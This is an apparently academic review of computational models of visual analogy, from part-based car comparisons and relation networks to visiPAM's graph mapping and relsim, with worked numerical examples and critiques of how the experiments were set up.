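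The model then discards most of this detail. It merges the 31 parts into 13 categories, so that all four doors count as "door", and works out what proportion of the segmented pixels belongs to each category. Five more numbers give the car's type: sedan, SUV, station wagon, truck or minivan. Every image thus becomes a list $f$ of 18 numbers, and the model picks the option

$$\hat{D} = \underset{D}{\arg\min}\; 1 - \cos(f_B - f_A,\; f_D - f_C).$$

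The cosine is the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The model therefore chooses the option whose difference from its whole car is closest in direction to the difference between the source close-up and the source car.

A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose there are only four part categories (door, wheel, roof and front) and two car types (sedan and SUV), in that order. The whole sedan is $f_A$ = (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 0), the close-up of its door is $f_B$ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and the whole SUV is $f_C$ = (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 1). Going from the sedan to its door, the proportion of door rises by 0.6, the other three parts fall by 0.2 each and the type stays the same:

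$$f_B - f_A = (0.6, -0.2, -0.2, -0.2, 0, 0).$$

| Option | Difference from the whole SUV | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| SUV door | (0.7, −0.2, −0.3, −0.2, 0, 0) | 0.995 |
| Sedan door | (0.7, −0.2, −0.3, −0.2, 1, −1) | 0.496 |
| SUV front | (−0.3, −0.2, −0.3, 0.8, 0, 0) | −0.374 |
| Sedan front | (−0.3, −0.2, −0.3, 0.8, 1, −1) | −0.205 |

The SUV door is clearly the best answer. The sedan door is the right part, but going from an SUV to a sedan door changes the car type, which stayed the same in the source.

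In the real problems, the scores of the right and wrong answers are closer. A piece of the SUV that is 70% door and 30% wheel would score 0.843, so the model has to segment the close-ups well. It also has to recognise the car. If it took the SUV door for a sedan door, the score of the right answer would fall from 0.995 to 0.496, below that of the mixed piece. This kind of mistake must have been common, because the model, which had trained only on whole cars, named the type correctly for every whole car in the problems but for only 71% of the close-ups.

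The example also suggests why the direction the cars face would matter to the model. If the SUV faces the camera, its front might fill 70% of the picture, its roof 15%, its wheels 10% and its doors only 5%. The right answer then scores 0.919 instead of 0.995, although the SUV and its door haven't changed.

### Relations as differences

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, trace the idea of representing a relation by subtraction to Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973). Rumelhart and Abrahamson placed animal names as points in a space and treated the relation between two animals as the arrow from one point to the other. Two pairs are analogous if their arrows match, so that the four points form a parallelogram. The idea returned in the 2010s with word embeddings. Adding the difference between "queen" and "king" to "man" gives a point very close to "woman", although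 nobody had trained the embeddings on analogies.

Ichien and colleagues' group had already studied picture analogies in 2019, using 18 four-term problems made of line drawings and clip art, each with four answer options. Most of the relations concerned what things are or do, not how they look. A vision network that compared differences between its embeddings of the drawings still did better than guessing. The researchers suggested that such embeddings reflect the typical surroundings of objects. Aeroplanes and eagles both tend to appear against the sky, and ships and fish with water.

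A second model, BART, worked from words and was more successful. It learns relations such as opposite, cause and effect, or category and member from labelled pairs of words. It described any pair of words by 258 probabilities, one for each of its 129 relations and one for the reverse of each. It then chose the option whose probabilities were most like those of the source pair.

| Method | Problems solved |
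|---|---|
| Differences between word embeddings | 50% (9 of 18) |
| BART | 67% (12 of 18) |
| BART combined with the vision network | 78% (14 of 18) |

The combined model gave the vision network a weight of 0.3. The researchers chose that weight and one other setting themselves, though they found similar results over a broad range of settings as long as BART had the larger weight. Adding vision gained only two problems out of 18. BART also worked from captions that other researchers had written for the drawings, so a person had already identified the objects. In the car experiment, all the models start from pixels, without captions.

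### The scores

Ichien and colleagues gave all three models the 128 problems that people had solved. Besides overall accuracy, they measured the root-mean-square difference between each model's accuracy and people's across the eight types of problem that the three variations produce.

| Solver | Accuracy | Deviation from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | |
| Part-based comparison | 61% | 0.07 |
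| Relation Network | 56% | 0.17 |
| Siamese Network | 38% | 0.23 |

The 2023 article swaps the last two deviations, which must be a mistake, because a model that averages 23 points below people can't deviate from them by only 17 points. The 2021 paper by Ichien and colleagues reports 0.17 for the Relation Network and 0.24 for the Siamese Network. It also reports a slightly lower accuracy for the Relation Network, 53%.

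Like people, the part-based model was more accurate on problems with cars facing the same way, whole parts or visible regions. Both networks also did better when the cars faced the same way, but neither showed all three effects. Ichien and colleagues put more weight on this pattern than on the overall scores because two solvers can reach the same score in different ways.

But the numbers behind the pattern are small. Each type has 16 problems, so one more right answer raises a model's accuracy by six points. People's scores on visible and hidden regions differ by four points, which for a model is two or three problems out of 64. If each of a model's three effects had an even chance of pointing either way, all three would point the same way as people's one time in eight. The researchers also shrank the images for the part-based model to half size because that gave the best results, both on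 labelling parts and on these problems, so its exact match with the human average is partly a result of tuning on the test.

### Hiding the whole cars

The Relation Network solved only about six fewer problems than the part-based model. Ichien and colleagues also tested the models with the two whole cars removed from each problem, leaving only the source close-up and the four options. The Siamese Network and the part-based model fell to chance, as any solver that uses the relation between car and part should, but the Relation Network gave exactly the same answers as before.

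It had learned to pick the option that looks most like the source close-up without being identical to it. This shortcut works because of how the researchers built the options. When the close-up shows a sedan's door, that same door is among the options, and the next most similar picture is usually the SUV's door, which is correct. The result is less informative for the part-based model, whose formula subtracts the whole cars and so can't ignore them, than for the Siamese Network, which did use the whole cars and scored 38%.

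Solvers could take a shortcut partly because every problem uses the same relation, between a whole and one of its regions. Once a solver has seen that the close-up shows a door, it only has to find the SUV's door, and the picture of the sedan adds little. Hill and colleagues' contrasting method would remove this redundancy, but it needs problems with more than one relation.

People sometimes use such shortcuts too. Peterson and colleagues compared the parallelogram with a cruder *nearest neighbour rule*, which ignores the relation between A and B. If A is more similar to C than to B, the rule favours an answer similar to B; otherwise, it favours one similar to C. Two whole cars are more alike than a car and a close-up of its door, so here the rule would favour something like the close-up, much as the Relation Network did. On word analogies, the parallelogram was fairly good at predicting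 the answer that most people gave, but the nearest neighbour rule was generally better at predicting the full spread of their answers.

More training problems would probably not have improved the networks' scores. Ichien and colleagues trained them on 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 30,000 problems, and the scores stopped improving at or before 10,000. The Relation Network did very well on the 3,000 problems held back from its training collection, so its weakness appeared only on the more carefully constructed test. Ichien and colleagues attribute the weakness to the lack of any pressure on the networks to represent the relation between whole and part. The shortcut of ignoring the cars is a more specific explanation for the Relation Network, since nothing in its training penalised this.

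Beyond 10,000 training images, the part-based model got worse at labelling the parts in the test pictures, which suggests that it had begun to overfit. Its accuracy on the analogies kept rising, so better labels alone can't explain the improvement.

### Placing markers

Since a shortcut could answer about half of the four-term problems, Ichien and colleagues designed a second experiment without answer options. A red and a green marker sit on two parts of one car, such as a wheel and the roof, and the solver has to put matching markers on a car of a different type. The cars either face the same way or differ by 120 degrees, and every marked part is visible in both. The models got no further training.

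Forty-nine students took part, and the researchers excluded seven who weren't serious or moved the markers on fewer than half the trials. Participants could decline to place markers if they saw no analogy. More than 30% declined on 20 of the 120 problems, so the researchers tested the models on only the other 100.

To make the models place markers, the researchers cropped a square around the marker on the source car and used it as the close-up B. They slid a window of the same size across the target picture, five pixels at a time, and had each model choose among the hundreds of resulting patches. The next table gives the average distance in pixels between the markers and the average position that people chose. For the models, it shows the range over six window sizes, from 100 to 150 pixels. The cars were about 317 pixels wide and 202 high.

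| Solver | Cars facing the same way | Cars facing different ways |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 5.7 | 14.9 |
| Part-based comparison | 17.0–19.5 | 28.0–43.0 |
| Relation Network | 36.6–60.7 | 63.2–84.8 |
| Siamese Network | 66.4–98.3 | 72.6–107.5 |

The part-based model came much closer to people than either network at every window size. It was robust to window size, as Ichien and colleagues describe it, only when the cars faced the same way. When they faced different ways, its error grew by half as the window grew from 100 to 150 pixels. Even at its best, the model was two to three times as far from the average position as an individual person was.

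The experiment also showed the Relation Network's shortcut in more detail. The researchers mapped the score the network gave every position on the target car. When the source patch showed a bumper, the high scores lay around the bumper, and when it showed a wheel, they lay around the wheels. These maps stayed the same when the whole cars were missing from the input. When the researchers supplied the cars but replaced the source patch with a blank image, the network scored the background highest, the part of the picture that looks most like a blank.

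This experiment is stronger evidence than the first because the differences between the models are far larger. However, the marked parts were wheels, bumpers and roofs, all of which the segmentation network had learned to label. All four wheels also share one category, so the model can distinguish a front wheel from a back one only by what else is in the window, such as a bit of the hood.

### How far the data were the same

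This comparison is appealing because all three models start from the same kind of image. They trained on computer renderings of 3D cars from one collection, known as UDA-Part and earlier as CGPart. According to *Learning Part Segmentation through Unsupervised Domain Adaptation from Synthetic Vehicles* (2021), people made the collection by taking 21 detailed 3D models of vehicles in five categories, including bicycles and aeroplanes, selecting groups of surface patches on each model and typing in the name of the part. A computer can then render a model from any angle and label every pixel automatically.

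But the models learned different things from these renderings:

| | Part-based comparison | Relation and Siamese Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training items | 30,000 pictures of whole cars | 27,000 analogy problems |
| What the labels give | the part each pixel belongs to, and the type of car | which option is right |
| Close-ups in training | none | in every problem |
| Method of comparison | written by the researchers | learned |

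The labels differ greatly in how much information they provide. Every pixel in a rendered image has a label, so an image at half size has about 520,000 labels and the whole training set has nearly 16 billion. Neighbouring pixels mostly share a label, so the useful information is much less than that. The label for an analogy problem gives a network only the position of the right answer. The networks did have more pictures to learn from, since each problem contains seven.

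The part labels were also unusually well suited to the test, because they included the door, window, hood, windshield, trunk, bumper, headlight and wheel that appear in the problems. The distinction between a whole part and an arbitrary piece depends on boundaries that people marked on the 3D models. When the part-based model does better on whole parts than on pieces, as people do, its performance partly reflects human judgement about where one part ends and the next begins. The networks had no such labels, although the researchers used them to crop the close-ups for the problems.

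In a control experiment, Ichien and colleagues retrained the Relation Network on the analogy problems, using the part-based model's 18-number lists as input instead of pixels. The network stopped using the shortcut, but its accuracy didn't improve. So the part descriptions alone don't explain the part-based model's score, and its built-in subtraction must also contribute.

The reverse experiment would apply the subtraction to embeddings from a network that had never seen part labels. In the 2019 study, a rough version of this experiment, the vision network beat chance on drawings. That is weak evidence that subtraction can work without part labels, because the drawing problems were very different from the car problems.

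Every test picture was new to the models, but the cars apparently were not, because both training and testing used a single 3D model for each type of car. The experiment therefore shows how the models deal with new views and combinations of familiar cars. *Segment Any Vehicle* (2025) criticises UDA-Part for its fixed viewpoints and for synthetic images that lack variation in the surroundings. The first criticism doesn't apply here, since Ichien and colleagues rendered their own images from random camera positions, but the second does. The paper's own dataset has 11,665 images of real vehicles with labels for 13 kinds of part, which would be enough to train a segmentation network for a test with photographs.

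The experiment is therefore a fair test of two whole approaches, but not of two ways of learning from the same information. People gave the part-based model a vocabulary of parts and a rule for comparing them, whereas the networks had to learn both from correct answers.

### Is a difference of proportions a relation?

Ichien and colleagues say that their part-based model compares relations. By the definitions of Falkenhainer and colleagues, it computes quantities, because a relation has to be true or false. The proportion of door in a picture is a function of the picture, as pressure is a function of the beaker, and the difference between two such proportions is also a quantity. A program could express a relation between the proportions as greater(door-share(B), door-share(A)), but the part-based model has no such statements.

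The 18 numbers also don't record where the parts are. An upside-down picture of a sedan has the same proportions of door, wheel and roof as an upright one, so the model can't represent that the roof is above the doors. Webb and colleagues' visiPAM can, because it matches graphs of parts that include spatial relations. Like the part-comparison model, it isn't trained on the matching task.

The subtraction preserves the order of the two pictures. Swapping the whole sedan and the door reverses every sign in the difference vector, so the new vector has a cosine of −1 with the original. This is a limited form of role binding, since the model distinguishes the whole from the part but has no roles for anything inside a picture.

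Gentner and her colleagues had objected to this kind of model long before the car experiment. Gentner and Wolff (2000) discuss A. E. Housman's remark that a poet can no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat. A model that maps one space of dimensions onto another, as Rumelhart and Abrahamson's does, could represent that poets are fiercer than poetry, but not that the poet *pursues* poetry as the terrier pursues the rat. For the same reason, a difference in part proportions can't distinguish a door that belongs to the car from one that leans against it.

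Comparing cars with cars hides this limitation. The source and target have the same kinds of parts in roughly the same arrangement, so in Gentner's terms the comparison is closer to literal similarity than to analogy. A door matches a door by appearance as well as by its place in the car. Gentner's preschoolers had to find a tree's knee, which requires matching parts that look nothing alike. The part-based model couldn't attempt that task because it would need a part category shared by the body and the tree.

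Peterson and colleagues used word embeddings to test how well subtraction captures different kinds of relations. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in two word pairs were, and compared the ratings with the cosine between the pairs' difference lists. Cosine predicted the ratings best for pairs of an agent and its instrument, such as farmer and tractor, and not at all for relations of similarity and contrast. Since the car problems contain only one kind of relation, the model's success with them is little evidence of how well subtraction would work on others.

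Whatever the embeddings, the cosine between two differences is the same whichever pair comes first, but people's judgements sometimes depend on the order. They gave an average rating of 4.76 when "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run" and 2.36 when the order was reversed. When "angry : smile" comes first, people may read each pair as a state and something that a person in that state has no wish to do, which fits both pairs. When "exhausted : run" comes first, they may think that running makes a person exhausted, but smiling doesn't make a person angry. Order made a significant difference for 75 of 500 comparisons, where chance would produce about 25.

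People's judgements also violate the rule that two things close to a third can't be very far from each other. "Nurse : patient" goes well with "mother : baby", and "mother : baby" with "frog : tadpole", but "nurse : patient" doesn't go with "frog : tadpole". Peterson and colleagues found violations in nine of the twelve triples they tested. A pair of words can stand in several relations, and people choose whichever fits the comparison, whereas a fixed pair of embeddings has only one difference. The experiments don't rule out embeddings that change with the context, which might avoid the problem.

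A newer approach learns relational similarity from language instead of from a list of parts. In *Relational Visual Similarity*, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) start from examples such as a row of matches at successive stages of burning, which resembles a row of bananas at successive stages of ripening. They collected 532 groups of images that share such a pattern. A vision-language model wrote one caption for each group, with placeholders for the objects, and people checked the captions. They then trained a captioning model on these groups and used it to write the same kind of caption for about 114,000 images. Finally, they trained a vision-language model to place each image close to its own caption and far from the captions of other images.

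Standard measures of image similarity do poorly on relational similarity. Nguyen and colleagues had each measure retrieve the most similar image from a collection of about 28,000, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how alike the two images' relations were from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.56 for images chosen by LPIPS, which measures low-level appearance, and 5.91 for those chosen by CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with ordinary captions. In Nguyen and colleagues' own method, people supply the idea of a shared pattern and captions are used to extend it to new images, so nobody has to list parts as the car experiment required. The method still produces a single embedding, without separate roles or objects that a matching program could use.

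Ichien and colleagues don't present the part-based model as a full theory of visual analogy. It can only choose among options it is given. A person who sees that an up arrow is to a down arrow as "<" is to a blank can fill in ">" without any options. To do the same, the model would need a way to complete a partial list of numbers and then a way to draw the result. It also describes each image only once, whereas Lovett and Forbus's program for Raven's matrices redescribes an image when a comparison goes badly. Ichien and colleagues suggest letting the model sample a new description whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, but there would be little reason to do so on the car problems, which they chose for having only one obvious description.

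## visiPAM: mapping parts with features from pretrained vision models

The part-based model in the car experiment doesn't represent where a door or a wheel is, and it can only compare objects that share its list of parts. Webb and colleagues removed both limits in visiPAM (visual Probabilistic Analogical Mapping), which describes each part by its appearance and each pair of parts by their relative positions, then looks for the mapping that best preserves both. The descriptions of appearance come from networks that other researchers had already trained for other purposes, and visiPAM is not trained on analogies.

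### From an image to a graph

visiPAM represents an object as a *graph*, a set of nodes connected by edges. Each node stands for a part. Every ordered pair of parts has its own edge, so an object with ten parts has 10 nodes and 90 edges. Each node and each edge carries a list of numbers.

For photographs, the node lists come from iBOT, a vision transformer trained on the ImageNet photographs without their labels. During training, some patches of each image were hidden, and iBOT had to predict a learned code for each hidden patch. Webb and colleagues hoped that this training would capture general visual appearance, not only what helps to name an object. iBOT divides a photograph into 196 patches and produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each. visiPAM describes a part such as an ear by blending the lists for the patches around a point marked on it.

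The edge lists come from plain geometry. Let $c_i$ and $c_j$ be the positions of two parts and $c_0$ the centre of the object. The edge from part $i$ to part $j$ contains three cosines,

$$\cos(c_i-c_j,\;c_i-c_0),\quad \cos(c_i-c_0,\;c_j-c_0),\quad \cos(c_i-c_j,\;c_j-c_0),$$

and three differences in position,

$$\frac{c_j-c_i}{R},\quad \frac{c_i-c_0}{R},\quad \frac{c_j-c_0}{R},$$

where $R$ is the distance that the parts span in each direction. In a flat image each difference has a horizontal and a vertical component, so an edge has nine numbers. If a horse's parts span 100 pixels across and 80 down, and its tail is 80 pixels to the right of its head and 10 pixels lower, the first difference is 0.8 across and 0.125 down.

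The edge from tail to head has the opposite signs, so the graph distinguishes the two directions. It also keeps the parts, the relations and the endpoints of each relation separate, which makes it a structured representation. But its relations are unnamed measurements, so a small change in tilt barely alters an edge and never switches it from *above* to *right-of*.

### A mapping method first used on words

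visiPAM's matching method comes from Lu, Ichien and Holyoak (2022), in *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping With Semantic Relation Networks*, who designed it for analogies between words. Each node was a word, described by an embedding that a program called Word2vec had learned from news articles. Each edge was the relation between two words, described by BART, the model that had solved some of the picture analogies from captions. By then BART had learned 135 relations. For any pair of words it estimated how likely each relation and its reverse was to hold, and how likely the first word was to fill the first role. This gave 540 numbers per edge.

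Earlier work had also tried to avoid hand-coded relations. *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (2008) describes a program that derived the relation between two terms from how often certain word patterns occurred with them in a large body of text. Its test set had twenty mapping problems, half from science and half from common metaphors.

Lu and colleagues tested their method on sets of three words. People saw an ordered set such as *weapon, gun, rifle* and had to arrange *beagle, mammal, dog* to match it. Only the three relations together determine the order, because *weapon* and *gun* are a category and a member, as are *mammal* and *dog*, and *dog* and *beagle*.

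The 1,280 people whose answers counted got 74% of these problems entirely right. The model got 83%, and people may have scored lower because some of the online volunteers made little effort. When Lu and colleagues replaced BART's relations with differences between word embeddings, the model did much worse. A search through every possible order, using BART's relations, got 69%. This search weighted all relations equally, whereas the probabilistic method first rescales the similarities so that a relation resembling many others counts for less than a distinctive one.

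### Scoring a mapping

visiPAM scores a mapping by the formula

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{i'}\sum_{j'\neq i'} M_{ii'}M_{jj'}\,\mathrm{sim}(r_{ij},r_{i'j'})}{N(N-1)} \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{\sum_i\sum_{i'} M_{ii'}\,\mathrm{sim}(o_i,o_{i'})}{N}.$$

Here $M_{ii'}$ is the strength, from 0 to 1, with which part $i$ of the source maps to part $i'$ of the target. The lists for parts are $o$, the lists for edges are $r$, and $N$ is the number of parts. The similarity of two lists is their cosine, as in the part-based car model. The first fraction is the average similarity of matched edges, and the second is the average similarity of matched parts. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

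Each pair of edges counts in proportion to $M_{ii'}M_{jj'}$, so it supports a mapping only to the extent that both pairs of endpoints correspond. This is a graded version of the Structure-Mapping Engine's rule that the arguments of matched statements must also match. The formula has no counterpart to systematicity, because every part has an edge to every other and there are no higher-order relations.

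Suppose two photographs each show a horse facing left, with one point marked on a front leg and one on a back leg. Because of the lighting, each leg looks slightly more like the wrong leg in the other picture. The node similarities are 0.6 for the right pairs and 0.7 for the swapped ones. The edge from front leg to back leg points the same way in both pictures, so edge similarity is 0.9 under the right mapping and −0.9 under the swapped one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are:

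| Mapping | Edges | Nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Swapped | 0.5 × (−0.9) | 0.5 × 0.7 | −0.10 |

Node similarity alone would favor the swap. In their main experiments, Webb and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which gives far more weight to appearance, but the correct mapping would still score higher, 0.63 to 0.54. The swap scores higher only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.95.

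If the second horse faced right, direction would favour the wrong mapping in this simplified case. But visiPAM's real edges also contain the three cosines, which mirroring does not change, and appearance has most of the weight. Webb and colleagues found that mirroring the target images did not affect visiPAM's accuracy.

### The preference for one-to-one mappings

The program treats the choice of mapping as a problem in probability. The formula above is the logarithm of how well a mapping explains the two graphs, and a prior favours mappings in which each part has one partner:

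$$p(M) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\sum_{i'} M_{ii'}\log M_{ii'}\Big).$$

For a strict one-to-one mapping the sum is zero, its highest possible value. If each of two parts maps half to one partner and half to the other, the sum is −1.39 and the prior is lower. Webb and colleagues write that a higher $\beta$ means a stronger preference for one-to-one mappings. In the printed formula, a larger $\beta$ has the opposite effect because dividing by it shrinks the penalty, but the search procedure behaves as they describe.

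Ten parts allow 3.6 million one-to-one mappings, so the program doesn't check them all. It starts with every part mapping equally to every other and then repeats a few steps:

1. For each possible pair of parts, it adds up the support from their own similarity and from the similarity of their edges, weighted by how strongly the parts at the other ends currently map.
2. It raises $e$ to the power of $\beta$ times that support, which widens the gap between strong and weak pairs.
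3. It rescales the table until the strengths in each row and each column add up to 1.
4. It increases $\beta$ slightly.

In the example with two legs, all four strengths start at 0.5. The support for matching front leg to front leg is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.525, and the support for matching front leg to back leg is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.9) + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.125. With only two legs, the gap between these values stays at 0.4 in every round, so the strength of the right mapping depends only on $\beta$. It is 0.51 when $\beta$ is 0.1, 0.88 when $\beta$ is 5 and 0.98 when $\beta$ is 10. With more parts, pairs that gain strength early add more support to the pairs that fit with them. Webb and colleagues ran 500 rounds for photographs.

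### Matching parts in photographs

*Structured Set Matching Networks for One-Shot Part Labeling* (Choi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task on which Webb and colleagues tested visiPAM. Each problem has two photographs of the same kind of animal, each with ten marked points. The points in the first photograph have names, such as nose or left ear, and the solver has to assign the same names to the points in the second.

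Choi and colleagues also built a network for the task, the Structured Set Matching Network. It learns to score how alike two parts look and how plausible the relations among the matched parts are, and it allows only one-to-one mappings. They trained it on 37,330 problems with cows, dogs, people and sheep. The 9,060 test problems showed only cats and horses, so the network couldn't learn during training what each part of those animals looks like.

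visiPAM had no training on the task. Webb and colleagues also tried it on problems that match a cat to a horse and on problems with two cars or two planes:

| Solver | Same animal | Cat to horse | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| visiPAM | 63.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| visiPAM, nodes only | 55.5% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| visiPAM, edges only | 47.8% | 51.5% | 63.7% |
| Choi and colleagues' network | 46.6% | | |
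| Guessing | 10% | 20% | 26% |

The cat-to-horse problems have only five parts and the vehicle problems about four on average, so correct matches are easier to guess. The vehicle score is also an average over planes and cars. visiPAM matched 42.5% of plane parts correctly, which implies about 96% for car parts. Planes appear in photographs from every angle, and the positions of their parts in the image change a great deal with the angle.

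visiPAM's lead over the trained network on the original task is 16.6 points. Of these, 8.9 remain when it uses node similarity alone, so more than half of the gain comes before any relation enters. The trained network learned to see from the matching task itself, using an encoder with only two convolutional layers. iBOT is a much larger network that had learned from ImageNet, which includes cats and horses, although it never received their names. A fairer test of the mapping method would give iBOT's features to Choi and colleagues' network as well. Webb and colleagues compared visiPAM only with that network's published score.

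The edges-only version uses only the coordinates of the marked points, not the pixels, yet it does slightly better than a network trained on thousands of photographs. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a simpler method that also ignored appearance scored 26.9%. It looked for the matching in which stretching, turning and shifting one set of points brought it closest to the other. Much of the information in this task is therefore in the positions of the points, which a person supplied.

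Adding relations to good features raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7.9 points over nodes alone, even though the relations had a weight of only 0.1. Because both kinds of similarity helped, Webb and colleagues suggest that the pull of similar objects, which psychologists have often treated as a weakness in human analogy, is partly a useful guide for people in realistic scenes. It is useful in this task, since a horse's head usually looks like another horse's head. But by Gentner's definitions, a comparison between two horses is a literal similarity rather than an analogy. Lu and colleagues got their best results on sets of words by giving the similarity of individual words a weight of only 0.1, because a weapon has little in common with a mammal except its place among the other words.

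Many of visiPAM's errors confuse left and right, such as a horse's left and right feet. The two feet look alike, so the node lists do little to distinguish them. The cosines are also the same for a foot and its mirror image, which leaves only the differences in position, and these depend on the horse's pose.

### Chairs and horses

To test more distant comparisons, Webb and colleagues adapted the task in which Gentner asked children to find a tree's knee. People saw two images, each showing a chair or an animal, and had to move two markers to the places on the second object that corresponded to the marked places on the first. The experiment used eight chairs, eight animals and 192 pairs of images.

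visiPAM received 3D data instead of the images. Each object was a *point cloud*, about 2,000 points sampled from the surface of a computer model. A second pretrained network had learned to label the parts of roughly 17,000 man-made objects, including chairs, but no animals. The program ignored the network's labels and used the 64 numbers that one of its middle layers gives for each point. It then grouped the points into eight clusters with similar numbers. These usually corresponded to sensible parts, such as a leg or a head, and became the nodes. The edges used the same formulas as before, in three dimensions.

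After mapping the clusters, visiPAM found the cluster nearest to each source marker, then found the point in the most similar place in the matching target cluster. It used the camera angle to convert that point to a position in the image.

Webb and colleagues analyzed data from 41 of 59 students, excluding five who weren't serious or moved few markers and 13 who moved none in at least one condition. People's markers were on average 8 pixels from the mean placement when both objects were animals or both were chairs, and 32 pixels when one was a chair and the other an animal. Unlike visiPAM, which always places its markers, people could decline to place one. They did so for 31% of markers in the mixed pairs and 6% in the others.

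Across all pairs, visiPAM's markers were on average 25 pixels from the mean human placement, compared with 20 for individual people, on objects about 213 pixels high and 135 wide. Like people, it was further from the mean on mixed pairs, particularly when the target was an animal. Across problems, its distances correlated with people's at 0.70, falling to 0.61 with nodes only and 0.60 with edges only. The correlation shows that visiPAM tended to be furthest from the mean on the problems where people disagreed most, but it doesn't measure whether visiPAM chose the same places as people.

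The mean placement is also a questionable standard for the mixed pairs. Some people matched the back of a chair to the horse's head and others to the horse's back, so the average is a spot that neither group chose. Webb and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two clusters of human answers wherever the placements split, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

An earlier version of the model shows how much its performance depends on the choice of spatial relations. Fu, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *From Vision to Reasoning*, described each edge by the three cosines alone and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The model's markers were 29 pixels from the human mean, with a correlation of 0.58. With edges only, the correlation was 0.12. The cosines don't change when an object rotates, so a chair has the same edges upside down, and the edges don't record that the legs are below the seat. Adding differences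 in position probably accounts for much of the later improvement, although the two studies also differed in their participants and in how the model placed its markers.

### What was still supplied

The two tests leave visiPAM different amounts of work. In the photographs, annotators had already outlined the parts. The marked points were the centres of those outlines, and the centre of the whole object, which every edge uses, also came from them. Both images had the same set of parts, so the program never had to determine whether a part was hidden or missing. It only had to match ten points with ten points and subtract coordinates to extract relations.

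The 3D test needed no marked parts, but the point clouds contained the complete shape of each object, including the sides that people had to infer from one image. Webb and colleagues list as a limitation the lack of a way to get such 3D descriptions from ordinary images. The chairs also came from the collection on which the pretrained network had learned to label parts.

In both tests the researchers defined relations as angles and differences in position. This list is incomplete, because adding whether two parts are connected improved accuracy on the photographs, and the connections did not come from the pixels. The list is still much shorter and more general than the one Lovett and Forbus wrote for Raven's matrices, and it works on cluttered photographs. However, it can't express what a part is for, and Webb and colleagues found that functional and other non-visual knowledge contributed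 significantly to people's choices. They suggest adding word embeddings to represent this knowledge.

visiPAM also describes each image once, before the mapping begins, and never revises the description. Webb and colleagues propose letting the mapping adjust which visual features count, which would bring in some of the interaction that Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had asked for.

### Better features and more examples

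Later work supports the view that pretrained features contain much of the information needed to match parts. *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports 95.5% accuracy at matching regions of faces using DINOv3, a vision network, with its weights fixed. Faces are an easy case because their layout is unusually regular.

Matching accuracy depends a good deal on how the network was pretrained. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) compares networks on a standard set of image pairs with marked points, counting a match as correct if it lands close enough to the right spot. With each network's ordinary patch output, a network trained on images with captions scored 35.6%, one trained to classify images scored 31.0%, and one trained to fill in hidden patches scored 19.5%. The last network's score rose to 32.2%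 when the researchers used a different set of its internal values. A nodes-only score like visiPAM's therefore depends partly on which network, and which part of it, supplies the embeddings.

Even with newer features, matching each point to its most similar counterpart leaves room for improvement. *Manifold Embedding of Deep Image Features for Image Matching* (2026) reports that this rule, applied to DINOv2 features, scores 81.2% on images of cars but 51.5% on a more varied set. The paper's own method, which also isn't trained on labelled matches, does substantially better. This result is consistent with visiPAM's gain from adding relations to nodes, although the method matches points densely across an image rather than using a graph of parts.

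visiPAM compares two images at a time, whereas people can extract a general pattern from several. *Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction* (2025) extends this line of work to learning a visual concept from a few examples. A *schema* is a description of the structure that the examples have in common.

### Learning to measure relational similarity

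Nguyen and colleagues took a different approach with relsim, which measures how similar the patterns in two images are. They assume that these patterns are as similar as the images' *anonymous captions*, which have placeholders for the objects. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the embeddings of the images and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are those of the captions, then $\cos(v_1, v_2)$ should be close to $\cos(t_1, t_2)$.

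In the retrieval test, GPT-4o gave images found with relsim an average rating of 6.77 out of 10, compared with 5.91 for CLIP, the best of the standard measures. In direct comparisons, people preferred relsim's image in 42.5% to 60.7% of cases, depending on the measure it was compared with, and some of the remaining cases were ties.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained CLIP and DINO, vision networks without a language model, on the same captions. Both improved but still performed worse than relsim. The researchers conclude that relational similarity requires the kind of general knowledge a language model has. The comparison only partly supports this conclusion, because relsim's vision-language model differs from CLIP and DINO in more than its knowledge of language.

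When a vision-language model wrote an anonymous caption from a single image, it tended to mention the particular objects, and searching with those captions scored only 5.33 and 4.86, worse than plain CLIP. A model could write much better captions when given a group of images with the same pattern. DORA benefits similarly from comparing examples.

The patterns are broader than relations in Gentner's sense. One caption describes a monochrome image with a single brightly coloured object, which is about colour contrast and has little to do with roles. Another describes clothing that exaggerates some object. relsim can therefore give a high score to two images with a similar style or visual trick even when there is no system of relations to map.

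A score also doesn't show which parts correspond. relsim may score a row of burning matches as similar to a row of ripening bananas, but it doesn't pair the freshest match with the greenest banana. It is better suited to finding a useful source, an earlier stage of analogy that Falkenhainer and colleagues left to other programs. A mapping method like visiPAM's could then align the two images, if something first located the parts.

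Nguyen and colleagues also used relsim to assess image generators. They collected 200 pairs of images that shared an idea and asked each system to carry the idea from the first image into a new one. The human-chosen second images scored 0.88 on average, two commercial systems from 2025 scored 0.82 and 0.84, and three open systems scored 0.71 to 0.74. On CLIP, which measures ordinary resemblance, the human-chosen images scored lowest, at 0.66, because they often showed quite different things from the first images.

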